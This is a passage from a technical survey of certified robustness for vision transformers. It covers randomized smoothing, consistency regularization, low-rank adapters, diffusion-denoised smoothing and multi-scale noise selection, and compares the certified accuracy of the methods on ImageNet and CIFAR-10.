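Cross-entropy is computed on each noisy copy separately, but the certified radius depends on how many copies of the same image agree. Several methods encourage this agreement more directly. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes the main ones and uses them all with ResNets. SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training, and MACER adds a loss term that stands in for the certified radius. Consistency regularization, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, replaces that term with one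 that is easier to optimize. Wu and colleagues used it to fine-tune their DMAE models.

Let F(x + η) be the list of scores, one per class, that the network gives a noisy copy, and let F̂(x) be the average of these lists over the noise. The loss for an image x with label y is

L = E[CE(F(x + η), y)] + λ E[KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + η))] + μ H(F̂(x))

- CE is the cross-entropy of noise-augmented training, which rewards high scores for the correct label.
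- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when every noisy copy gets the same scores and grows as the copies disagree.
- H is the entropy of the average scores, which is high when they are spread over several labels. Without this term, the network could achieve consistency by being equally unsure about every copy.

The weights λ and μ set the importance of the last two terms. Wu and colleagues used λ = 2 throughout, with μ = 0.5 at the two lower noise levels and 0.1 at σ = 1.0. They estimated the averages from a sample of noisy copies.

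A case with two classes and two noisy copies shows the effect, with λ = 2 and μ = 0.5:

| Correct label's scores on the two copies | CE | KL | H | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The top two rows have the same average score, 0.7. Cross-entropy alone is nearly equal for both, but the full loss is much lower for the pair that agrees. In the vote, two copies at 0.7 both count for the correct label, while a copy at 0.5 may or may not.

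Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the DMAE ViT-L with and without the two extra terms. The certified accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Noise level | Radius | Plain noise training | Consistency regularization | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69.5% | 72.4% | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 59.3% | 64.6% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 45.8% | 53.7% | 7.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 49.8% | 53.0% | 3.2 |
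| 1.0 | 2.0 | 35.9% | 41.5% | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 21.8% | 27.5% | 5.7 |

At each noise level, the gain grows with the radius, as expected from the radius formula. Each certificate is based on 10,000 noisy copies of the image. At σ = 0.5, an image can still have a certified radius of 0.5 when the model assigns more than 1,400 of those copies to other classes, but a radius of 1.5 allows at most three such copies.

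Consistency regularization can also benefit convolutional networks. In published results that Wu and colleagues collected for a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 29% to 34% but lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 57% to 55%.

The plain-training column also gives an estimate of how much noisy pre-training helps after full fine-tuning. BEiT-Large is the same size as the DMAE ViT-L, and Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned it with plain noise training, but it was pre-trained on clean images. It trails the DMAE by 2.4 points at radius 0.5 and by about 7.5 at radii 1.0 and 1.5, even though it had learned from about eleven times as many images. The estimate is rough because the recipes also differ in other ways. Still, the gap at radius 0.5 is much smaller than the 32 points between MAE and DMAE in linear probing, which suggests that fine-tuning makes up most of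 the difference.

### Pre-training by aligning noisy views

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that they had difficulty training a ViT from scratch with a form of consistency regularization. They suspect the difficulty came from learning useful features and making consistent predictions at the same time. Their model, rRCM, instead learns consistent features first, during pre-training.

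Pre-training takes an image and one sample of noise, and adds the noise at two neighbouring strengths. The ViT turns both versions into vectors, u_i and v_i for the i-th image in a batch. The loss for that image is

−log [ exp(s(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s(u_i, v_j)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors and τ = 0.2. The loss is low when the two versions of an image have similar vectors and differ from the other images in the batch. Because neighbouring strengths form a chain from almost clean to almost pure noise, matching each link pulls the vectors of very noisy images toward those of clean ones. A second loss of the same kind compares differently cropped and recoloured versions of clean images. Without it, the network tends to settle on trivial features. After pre-training, the ViT converged smoothly with the consistency loss that had failed from scratch.

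On CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues pre-trained a 90-million-parameter model on the dataset's own images and reached a certified accuracy of 83.6% at radius 0 and 61.4% at radius 0.5. A large transformer can therefore be trained without outside data if the pre-training task is suitable. Adding noise to an existing task is not enough to make it suitable, because certified accuracy was much lower at every radius when they added Gaussian noise to MoCo-v3, an established method for comparing views of images, and fine-tuned the resulting ViT in the same way.

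DMAE outperforms rRCM on ImageNet at nearly the same model size, but Lei and colleagues leave it out of their comparison and describe their own results as the state of the art. With 10,000 samples per image, rRCM reaches a certified accuracy of 62.6% at radius 0.5 and 33.8% at 1.5, compared with 69.6% and 47.8% for the DMAE ViT-B. A deeper rRCM with 177 million parameters, certified with 100,000 samples, reaches 64.0% and 40.0%.

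### Training only a few parameters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and produces a separate copy of the network for each noise level. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, freeze a ViT-B/16 that has learned from clean images and train a small number of added parameters on noisy ones, with ordinary cross-entropy. They test three designs:

- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a correction to the matrices that compute queries and values in self-attention. The output W₀x becomes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is frozen and A and B are thin matrices. In a ViT-B, W₀ has 589,824 weights. At the rank of 2 that Fu and Wang use, A and B together have 3,072.
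- Prompt-tuning inserts 100 learned vectors into the input sequence of every block, where the image's own patches can attend to them.
- Adapters are small two-layer networks inside each block. They compress a vector to a few dimensions, apply a nonlinear function and expand it again.

The table shows how many parameters each design trains on CIFAR-10 and the accuracy that Fu and Wang report on ImageNet. The accuracies appear to be for radius 0.

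| Method | Trained parameters | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 86.6 million | 62.4% | 34.7% |
| LoRA | 0.08 million | 61.1% | 39.0% |
| Prompt-tuning | 0.93 million | 38.7% | 16.0% |
| Adapter | 3.39 million | 24.1% | 11.4% |

LoRA roughly matches full fine-tuning while training about a thousandth as many parameters. Both are well below the fully fine-tuned DMAE ViT-B, which has accuracies of 73.0% and 58.0% at radius 0.

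Fu and Wang also propose a version for networks whose weights are secret. A small trainable network generates a pattern h(x) to add to the image, and training estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs alone. As they write it, the classifier's input is clip(x + c·h(x)) + noise, where c scales the pattern and clip keeps values in range. Because the pattern depends on the image before noise is added, an attacker who changes x also changes the pattern. This is a problem for the guarantee, because the smoothing theorem covers only changes to the image that receives the noise.

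The certifying adapters of Deng and colleagues sit beside the network instead of inside its input. A frozen feature extractor f_z and a trainable adapter f_a both process the noisy image, and a trainable linear layer f_y classifies the sum of their outputs:

F(x + ε) = f_y( f_z(x + ε) + f_a(x + ε) )

For a ViT, the adapter is a low-rank correction of rank 4. For a ResNet-110, it is a ResNet-18 without its final layer. On ImageNet, the ViT-L with an adapter has a certified accuracy of 75.4% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.5, slightly above the DMAE ViT-L. At radii of 2.0 and 3.0, it is about four to five percentage points below. These results are surprising because the network was adapted to noise only by training a small adapter with plain cross-entropy. BEiT-Large, with all its weights fine-tuned on noise, reached only 38.4% at radius 1.5.

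The CIFAR-10 figures in both papers are far above all others and warrant caution. Fu and Wang claim a lead of over 20 points, but their 98.2% for LoRA is for a noise level of 0.25, while the 76.7% for the best denoiser is for a radius of 0.25, as the original tables in Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, show. Deng and colleagues do report by radius, and their ViT-B has 92.8% at radius 1.0, compared with 37.7% for the DMAE.

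One possible explanation is that the noise was added after the images were enlarged. A standard ViT-B/16 needs 224×224 images, so CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. The network could then average the noise over 49 copies of each original pixel, which would cut a noise level of 0.25 to about 0.04. The radius would also apply to the enlarged image, so a radius of 1.0 would cover a change of only about 0.14 to the original. This cannot be the full explanation, because Deng and colleagues also report 65.1% at radius 1.0 for a ResNet-110, which needs no enlargement, against 41.2% for the next-best method in their table. Until someone reproduces these figures, the ImageNet results are the better guide.

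Small adapters also depend heavily on the noise level they were trained at. On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues' ViT-B adapter trained at σ = 0.25 classifies 75.8% of images correctly at that level but only 0.2% at σ = 1.0. The fully fine-tuned rRCM is less sensitive to this mismatch. When trained at 0.25 and tested at 1.0, it has a certified accuracy of 37.6% at radius 0, compared with 53.2% when trained at 1.0. To reduce the adapters' dependence on noise level, Deng and colleagues sum the outputs of three adapters, one per noise level, and fine-tune them together on mixed noise. The combination scores 73.3%, 62.8% and 41.7% at the three levels, within about four points of the single adapter trained for each level.

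### Adversarial training

Adversarial training can be combined with noise. At each step, an attack searches for a small perturbation that raises the loss on noisy copies of the image, and the network trains on the perturbed, noisy image. Yan and colleagues tested this on their ViT-Tiny, adding the noise after the patch embedding and using the older, looser PixelDP certificate. To isolate the effect of the attack, they trained another network with the same settings but no attack.

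On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 53.3% at radius 0.05 and from 32.7% to 43.4% at 0.1. Both networks had zero certified accuracy at 0.2. A third network, trained without attacks but with blended images and for about 2.7 times as long, outperformed both, reaching 57.7% at 0.05 and 45.3% at 0.1. For a small transformer, a longer and better training recipe therefore improved certified accuracy at least as much as adversarial training did.

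When Yan and colleagues trained a network on SVHN with noise and attacks from the start, it gave every image the same label for 300 epochs. They solved this by training on noise alone for 300 epochs, then adding the attack for another 150. This gave a certified accuracy of 51.3% at radius 0.1, compared with 46.3% when the last 150 epochs also used noise alone. The failed run also shows a weakness in certified accuracy as a measure. The failed network's certified accuracy stays at 19.6% however large the radius, because a network that always gives the same label is certified on every image for which that label is correct.

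## How can a transformer trained on clean images be certified behind a denoiser?

Training a transformer on noisy images changes its weights, and most methods need a new set of weights for each noise level. Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoising network in front of it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for companies that want to offer a robust version of their image-labelling service without maintaining a second model, and for customers of such services who have no access to the model.

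### Two networks as one base classifier

Let h be a classifier trained on clean images and D a denoiser, a network that takes a noisy image and returns a cleaner one of the same size. The base classifier is the two in sequence:

f(x + ε) = h(D(x + ε))

The smoothing theorem applies to the denoiser and transformer combined, as it does to any other classifier. The certificate covers only the smoothed version of this combination, so an attacker can still fool the transformer when it is used alone.

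The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise well enough for h to find the right label; it does not have to remove the attacker's perturbation. Earlier defences that cleaned images before classification did try to remove the perturbation, but they had no proof of robustness, and stronger attacks broke them.

Denoising without the vote and its certificate offers little protection. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pre-trained without labels, behind a light denoising step. Accuracy fell to 46.3% under one standard attack and 2.2% under another. Both attacks could change every pixel value by up to 3/255. On a 224×224 image, that is a Euclidean distance of up to 4.6, which is beyond the radii that smoothing usually certifies.

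The obvious way to train D is to minimize the squared error between its output and the clean image. Salman and colleagues found that another objective, the stability loss, gives better certificates:

L = E[ CE( H(D(x + ε)), h(x) ) ]

H is the list of scores that h computes, h(x) is the label h gives the clean image, and CE is the cross-entropy. The loss is low when h gives the denoised image the same label, whether or not that label is correct, so training needs no labelled images. Gradients pass through h to reach D, while the weights of h stay fixed. If those weights are secret, other classifiers can replace h during training.

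On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues first trained their denoisers on squared error and then fine-tuned them with the stability loss, because using that loss from the start would have taken too much compute. At radius 0.5, an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% without a denoiser and 33% with one. Its accuracy was 31% when the denoiser was trained on stand-in classifiers. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52% at the same radius.

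The fine-tuned denoisers left strange artifacts in the images, but more images could be certified with them than with denoisers trained only on squared error, whose output looked better. The vote counts only the classifier's labels, so the appearance of a denoised image matters only if it affects those labels.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. It learns to do this from images with widely varying amounts of noise. At timestep t, training turns a clean image x into

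x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε,  ε ~ N(0, I)

where α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The network receives x_t and t and learns to estimate the noise ε. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. This method is called diffusion denoised smoothing.

Smoothing adds noise to an image at full strength, while diffusion training also fades the image by a factor of √α_t. Multiplying the noisy copy x + σε by √α_t fades it in the same way, and the noise then has the right strength if √α_t σ = √(1 − α_t). That gives

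σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,  or  α_t = 1/(1 + σ²)

Each vote then takes five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the timestep t at which α_t = 1/(1 + σ²).
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t to get x_t.
4. Run the diffusion model once to get a noise estimate ε̂, and compute the denoised image x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂)/√α_t.
5. Classify x̂ and count the label.

The timestep depends only on σ, so a single search works for every noisy copy of every image. One diffusion model also handles all noise levels, whereas Salman and colleagues had to train a separate denoiser for each.

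The σ in these formulas must be on the diffusion model's own scale. Diffusion models usually represent pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as 0 to 1, so every distance doubles. A noise level of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and α_t is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The three usual noise levels convert as follows:

| σ on the 0-to-1 scale | σ on the −1-to-1 scale | α_t | Weight of the image, √α_t | Weight of the noise, √(1 − α_t) |
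|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A radius computed from the doubled σ must be halved to apply to the 0-to-1 scale. Forgetting to do so would double every certificate.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues denoised images with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and classified them with an off-the-shelf BEiT-Large. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 33% for the earlier ResNet-50 pipeline. The better denoiser accounts for only part of the gain, because BEiT-Large is also a much better classifier than ResNet-50, with 88.6% accuracy on clean images.

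### One denoising step or many

A diffusion model generates an image in hundreds of steps. Each step estimates the clean image, moves part of the way toward the estimate and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues found that the result is harder to classify than the output of a single step, even though it is much sharper.

The noisy copy already contains all the available information about the original image. The fresh noise added during the full diffusion process can only destroy some of it, and later steps fill the gaps with plausible detail. Like a DMAE, a single-step diffusion model returns roughly the average of the possible clean images, which is blurred but mostly faithful. The full process instead produces one sharp image from those possibilities. If the noisy copy could show either a dog or a cat, the process sometimes turns a dog into a detailed cat, and the classifier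 cannot recover the right label. The randomness seems to cause the harm, since a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, beat a single step on CIFAR-10.

A single denoising step may lose its advantage when the noise is very strong. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared several procedures on 250 ImageNet images, all with BEiT-Large as the classifier. One of them, the earlier method DensePure, runs the random reverse process several times on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote over the results.

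Their own method starts from pure noise and guides the reverse process toward the input image. At each step it replaces the model's estimate x̂ of the clean image with (1 − s)x̂ + s·x, where s is a small fraction, and then adds noise. The image x therefore influences the result only through a series of noisy observations. Observations with noise levels σ₁, …, σ_k together reveal as much about x as a single observation with noise level σ, where

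1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²

Four observations at noise level 2 are thus equivalent to one at noise level 1. The procedure keeps a running total of the information used and stops the guidance before the total exceeds the information in one observation at the chosen σ, so the usual radius formula still holds. Once the guidance stops, the remaining denoising can take one step or many.

The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0:

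| Procedure | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure, one run | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, vote over five runs | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided, one run | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Guided, vote over five runs | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided, then a single step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

At σ = 1.0, the single step has the highest score, although it beats DensePure with five runs by only one image. At the two higher noise levels, the best guided procedure beats the single step by 8.4 and 5.2 points. Shpilevskiy and colleagues suggest that at σ = 1.0 the noise is still weak enough for one step to work well on most images. Most certification work stops at that noise level, so researchers have little reason to run more steps.

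### What the denoiser learns from

A diffusion model that takes a single step at a fixed noise level does the same job as the denoisers of Salman and colleagues, which were specialists for that level. To find out why it does the job better, Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They then measured how accurately the same off-the-shelf ViT classified the denoised images:

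| Noise levels in the denoiser's training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level tested | 79.0% | 60.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| The full range of a diffusion model | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

The first row combines three specialist denoisers, and each does worse at its own noise level than a denoiser that also trained on other levels. Adding only weaker noise to the training is enough to help. A denoiser trained on levels from 0 to 0.25 gives 84.5% at σ = 0.25, compared with 79.0% for the specialist. But a denoiser fails on noise stronger than any in its training, and the specialist for 0.25 gives only 16.2% at σ = 0.5.

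At σ = 0.5, the accuracy of a ViT with fixed weights varies by 12 points depending only on how the denoiser was trained. Comparing a transformer behind one denoiser with a convolutional network behind another could therefore show a gap this large even if the architectures were equally good. The experiment measured accuracy under noise, not certified radii, but the radii depend on the same noisy predictions.

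The denoiser also needs suitable training images. The diffusion model in the ImageNet pipeline was trained on ImageNet, so the "off-the-shelf" method still relies on data from the task. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for task data by using a general text-to-image model.

Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed code instead of pixels, so they do not fit this pipeline, where the denoiser must remove noise that smoothing adds to the pixels. Choi and colleagues instead used the super-resolution stage of a pixel-based model, which normally turns a small image into a larger one. This stage takes two inputs, a noisy large image and an enlarged small one, and they gave it the same noisy photograph for both. It worked well only when they set the timestep for the second input higher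 than the one matching the actual noise level. They suggest that an enlarged image would contain less fine detail than the photograph, and that the higher timestep makes the model blur the excess detail.

Choi and colleagues used the same text-to-image model to generate a few example images from the class names, then fine-tuned both the denoiser and the classifier on them. They applied the method to CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The resulting classifier was more robust than an earlier version of CLIP that had been adversarially fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set.

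### Shifted statistics and invented content

Even a good denoiser does not return a clean image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* derives the difference by substituting the definition of x_t into the one-step formula:

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

Any error in the noise estimate remains in the image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised versions grew with the noise level, measured both in pixel values and by perceptual similarity. So the classifier receives images whose statistics differ from those of its training images, which is called covariate shift.

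A larger transformer does not seem to tolerate denoised images better. Belousov and colleagues passed clean photographs from the PascalVOC dataset through a single denoising step and classified them with three sizes of DINOv2:

| Model | Clean images | Light noise, denoised | Heavy noise, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| ViT-B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 82.4% |
| ViT-L | 97.5% | 98.0% | 83.5% |

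The heavy setting corresponds to a σ of about 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale and lowers each model's score by about 14 points. The larger models lead by only about as much as they do on clean images.

The other problem is hallucination, where the denoised image shows something that was not in the original. Carlini and colleagues suspect that this is why their pipeline does best at small radii and falls behind networks trained on noise at a radius of 3. A classifier can learn to handle blurred images, but it can't recover the right label if the denoiser has turned a dog into a convincing cat.

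In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) tested a ViT-B/16 from CLIP on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. A wrong label won more than half the votes on 7.6% of the images. On another 43.8%, the smoothed classifier failed because no label won a clear majority. A denoiser that consistently generates the same wrong object can therefore explain only a small part of the failures. The scattered votes could come from blur or from a denoiser that generates something different each time.

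### Fine-tuning on denoised images

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with their original labels. For the ViT on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points at radii from 0.25 to 1.0.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* goes further and trains on the noise that causes the most trouble:

min over φ of E[ max over ε of −log h_φ(x̂(ε))_y ]

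Here φ is the classifier's weights and y is the correct label. In practice, the method draws random noise, denoises the image and computes how the loss changes with the noise. It then moves the noise one small step in the direction that raises the loss, denoises again and trains on the result. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is unaffected.

With a BEiT-v2 base model on ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 40% off the shelf, 49% after ordinary fine-tuning and 56% with this method. At radius 2.0 the figures were 30%, 39% and 40%. The test used only 100 images, so the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain.

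Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite approach in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They argue that training on a denoised image that looks like a cat but is labeled "dog" teaches the classifier something false. Their method, FT-CADIS, therefore leaves out denoised images that no longer resemble their label.

For each training image, FT-CADIS denoises M noisy copies and keeps those that the classifier still labels correctly. The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy on these copies:

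L_SCE = (1/M) Σ CE(h(x̂), y), summed over the copies kept

If the classifier labels none of the denoised copies correctly, which can happen early in training, FT-CADIS keeps the copy with the highest score for the correct label. It repeats the selection at every training step, so copies excluded earlier can be used again once the classifier has adapted to denoised images.

The second part, the masked adversarial loss, applies only when the classifier labels all M copies correctly. An attack looks for a small change to each denoised copy that moves the classifier's scores as far as possible from their average over the M copies. The loss L_MAdv is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that the attack finds. The mask restricts this harder training to images whose content reliably survives denoising. The total loss is

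L = L_SCE + λ L_MAdv

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. Raising λ increases certified accuracy at large radii and lowers it at small ones.

On ImageNet, Jang and colleagues applied this loss to a ViT-B/16 and trained only a low-rank correction (LoRA) of 0.9 million parameters, about 1% of the model's 87 million. The fine-tuned model certified 39.4% of images at radius 2.0, compared with 29.5% for the off-the-shelf BEiT-Large, which has more than three times as many parameters.

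To see which parts of the method matter, they removed them one at a time at σ = 1.0, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives certified accuracy at four radii:

| Training loss | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FT-CADIS | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy on all copies, masked adversarial loss | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Cross-entropy on selected copies, adversarial loss without the mask | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
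| Cross-entropy on all copies only | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |

The masked adversarial loss accounts for most of the gain at large radii. Adding it to plain cross-entropy raises certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 17.3% to 21.9%, and selecting copies adds another 1.8 points. Without the mask, training fails. Certified accuracy stays flat at 10%, which suggests that the network gives nearly every image the same label, like the failed SVHN network of Yan and colleagues.

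The results support the selection of copies less clearly. Jang and colleagues introduced it to improve generalization, but it lowers certified accuracy at radius 0 by 4.3 points, possibly because the classifier itself selects the copies. Along with invented cats, it discards faithful but blurred dogs that it has not yet learned to recognize, which would have been useful for training. This would also explain why repeating the selection at every step matters. When the selection is fixed at the start, certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is only 16.4%, slightly below that of plain cross-entropy.

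Training on worst-case noise works without a mask, while FT-CADIS collapses without one. This may be because FT-CADIS changes the denoised image directly and can produce images that no denoiser would return. Training on worst-case noise changes the noise before denoising, so its training images are always real denoiser outputs. No published experiment compares the two methods with the same classifier and test images.

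The denoiser can be fine-tuned instead of the classifier. Jeong and Shin trained it to produce images that the classifier labels correctly. When two noisy copies led to the same wrong label, another loss pushed their predictions apart, so that the votes would split instead of strongly favoring that label. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, fine-tuning either the denoiser or the classifier raised the average certified radius from 0.639 to 0.664, and fine-tuning both raised it to 0.673. The small extra gain suggests that the two kinds of fine-tuning largely correct the same mismatch.

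### Choosing a noise level for each image

Since one diffusion model handles every noise level, a system can use different levels for different images. The multi-scale method of Jeong and Shin starts with the highest, σ = 1.0. If one label has more than half the votes, the system returns it. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5, then 0.25, and abstains if no level gives a majority.

The certificate has to account for the levels that the system skipped, because a perturbation could give a wrong label a majority at one of them. Suppose that the system stops at noise level σ_k, where the returned label has a share p of the votes. At each higher level σ_j, let q_j be the largest share of any other label. The certified radius is the smallest of

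σ_k Φ⁻¹(p)  and  σ_j Φ⁻¹(1 − q_j) for every higher level j

For example, suppose that at σ = 1.0 no label has a majority and the leading wrong label has 30% of the votes, while at σ = 0.5 the correct label has 95%. Ignoring sampling error, the vote at σ = 0.5 alone would give a radius of 0.82. But a perturbation of size 0.52 might raise the wrong label to 50% at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.52.

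On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, the multi-scale system had a certified accuracy of 69.0% at radius 0 and 14.6% at radius 2.0, compared with 30.6% and 12.6% for σ = 1.0 alone. At radius 0.5, it had 42.4%, much worse than the 61.4% for σ = 0.25 alone. However, σ = 0.25 alone cannot certify any radius above 0.8. Published tables often report the accuracy from the best noise level for each radius. Jeong and Shin argue that comparing a single classifier with such figures can be misleading, because no one system achieves them all.

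Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, object that the multi-scale method stops at the highest noise level where a label wins a majority, even if a lower level would give a larger radius. For example, a label with 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0 has a radius of 0.25, but 95% of the votes at σ = 0.5 would give it a radius of 0.82. They train a separate network to choose the noise level for each image, and prove that the guarantee holds as long as this network chooses the same level for every image within the certified radius. To ensure this, they smooth this network too, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

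Sun and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet with BEiT-Large and noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0. They fine-tuned the classifier for their own method and the denoiser for the multi-scale one, so the comparison does not isolate the choice of noise level. The table also includes an off-the-shelf BEiT-Large with a single noise level:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
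| Multi-scale, fine-tuned denoiser | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |
| σ = 0.5 only, off the shelf | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |

Dual smoothing beats the multi-scale method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but the off-the-shelf pipeline with σ = 0.5 beats both at those radii without fine-tuning. Choosing among noise levels helps only at radius 2.0, which σ = 0.5 cannot certify with 10,000 samples. At that radius, the multi-scale method leads by about eight points.

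## What accuracy do smoothed vision transformers reach at each noise level?

With light noise (σ = 0.25), the strongest smoothed vision transformers label about 82% of ImageNet test images correctly and certify about 74% at radius 0.5. With heavy noise (σ = 1.0), they label about 66% correctly and certify about 41% at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0 falls from about 90% to 50% over the same range of noise.

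### ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The DMAE and rRCM transformers classify noisy images directly. The other transformers classify images that a diffusion model has first denoised. BEiT-L is used off the shelf, FT-CADIS fine-tunes a ViT-B on denoised images, and the BEiT-v2 base model is trained on worst-case noise. The ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues is included for comparison.

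| σ | System | Year | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ResNet-50 | 2019 | 67.0 | 49.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Diffusion + BEiT-L | 2022 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | DMAE ViT-B | 2022 | 78.1 | 69.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | DMAE ViT-L | 2022 | 81.7 | 73.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | FT-CADIS | 2024 | 81.1 | 71.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | rRCM, deep | 2025 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
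| 0.5 | ResNet-50 | 2019 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Diffusion + BEiT-L | 2022 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | DMAE ViT-B | 2022 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 57.9 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | DMAE ViT-L | 2022 | 77.6 | 72.4 | 64.6 | 53.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | FT-CADIS | 2024 | 77.0 | 69.3 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | rRCM, deep | 2025 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Diffusion + BEiT-v2 | 2025 | 79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
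| 1.0 | ResNet-50 | 2019 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.0 | Diffusion + BEiT-L | 2022 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| 1.0 | DMAE ViT-B | 2022 | 58.0 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 41.7 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| 1.0 | DMAE ViT-L | 2022 | 65.7 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 47.9 | 41.5 | 27.5 |
| 1.0 | FT-CADIS | 2024 | 66.2 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 39.4 | – |
| 1.0 | rRCM, deep | 2025 | 57.2 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 32.6 | – |
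| 1.0 | Diffusion + BEiT-v2 | 2025 | 68 | – | – | – | 40 | 29 |

A zero marks a radius beyond the sampling limit, and a dash marks a missing figure. The rRCM results come from 500 test images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. The BEiT-v2 results come from only 100 images and the other transformer results from 1,000, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For BEiT-v2, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* lists only the result from the best noise level at each radius, but the accuracy at radius 0 printed beside each figure identifies that level.

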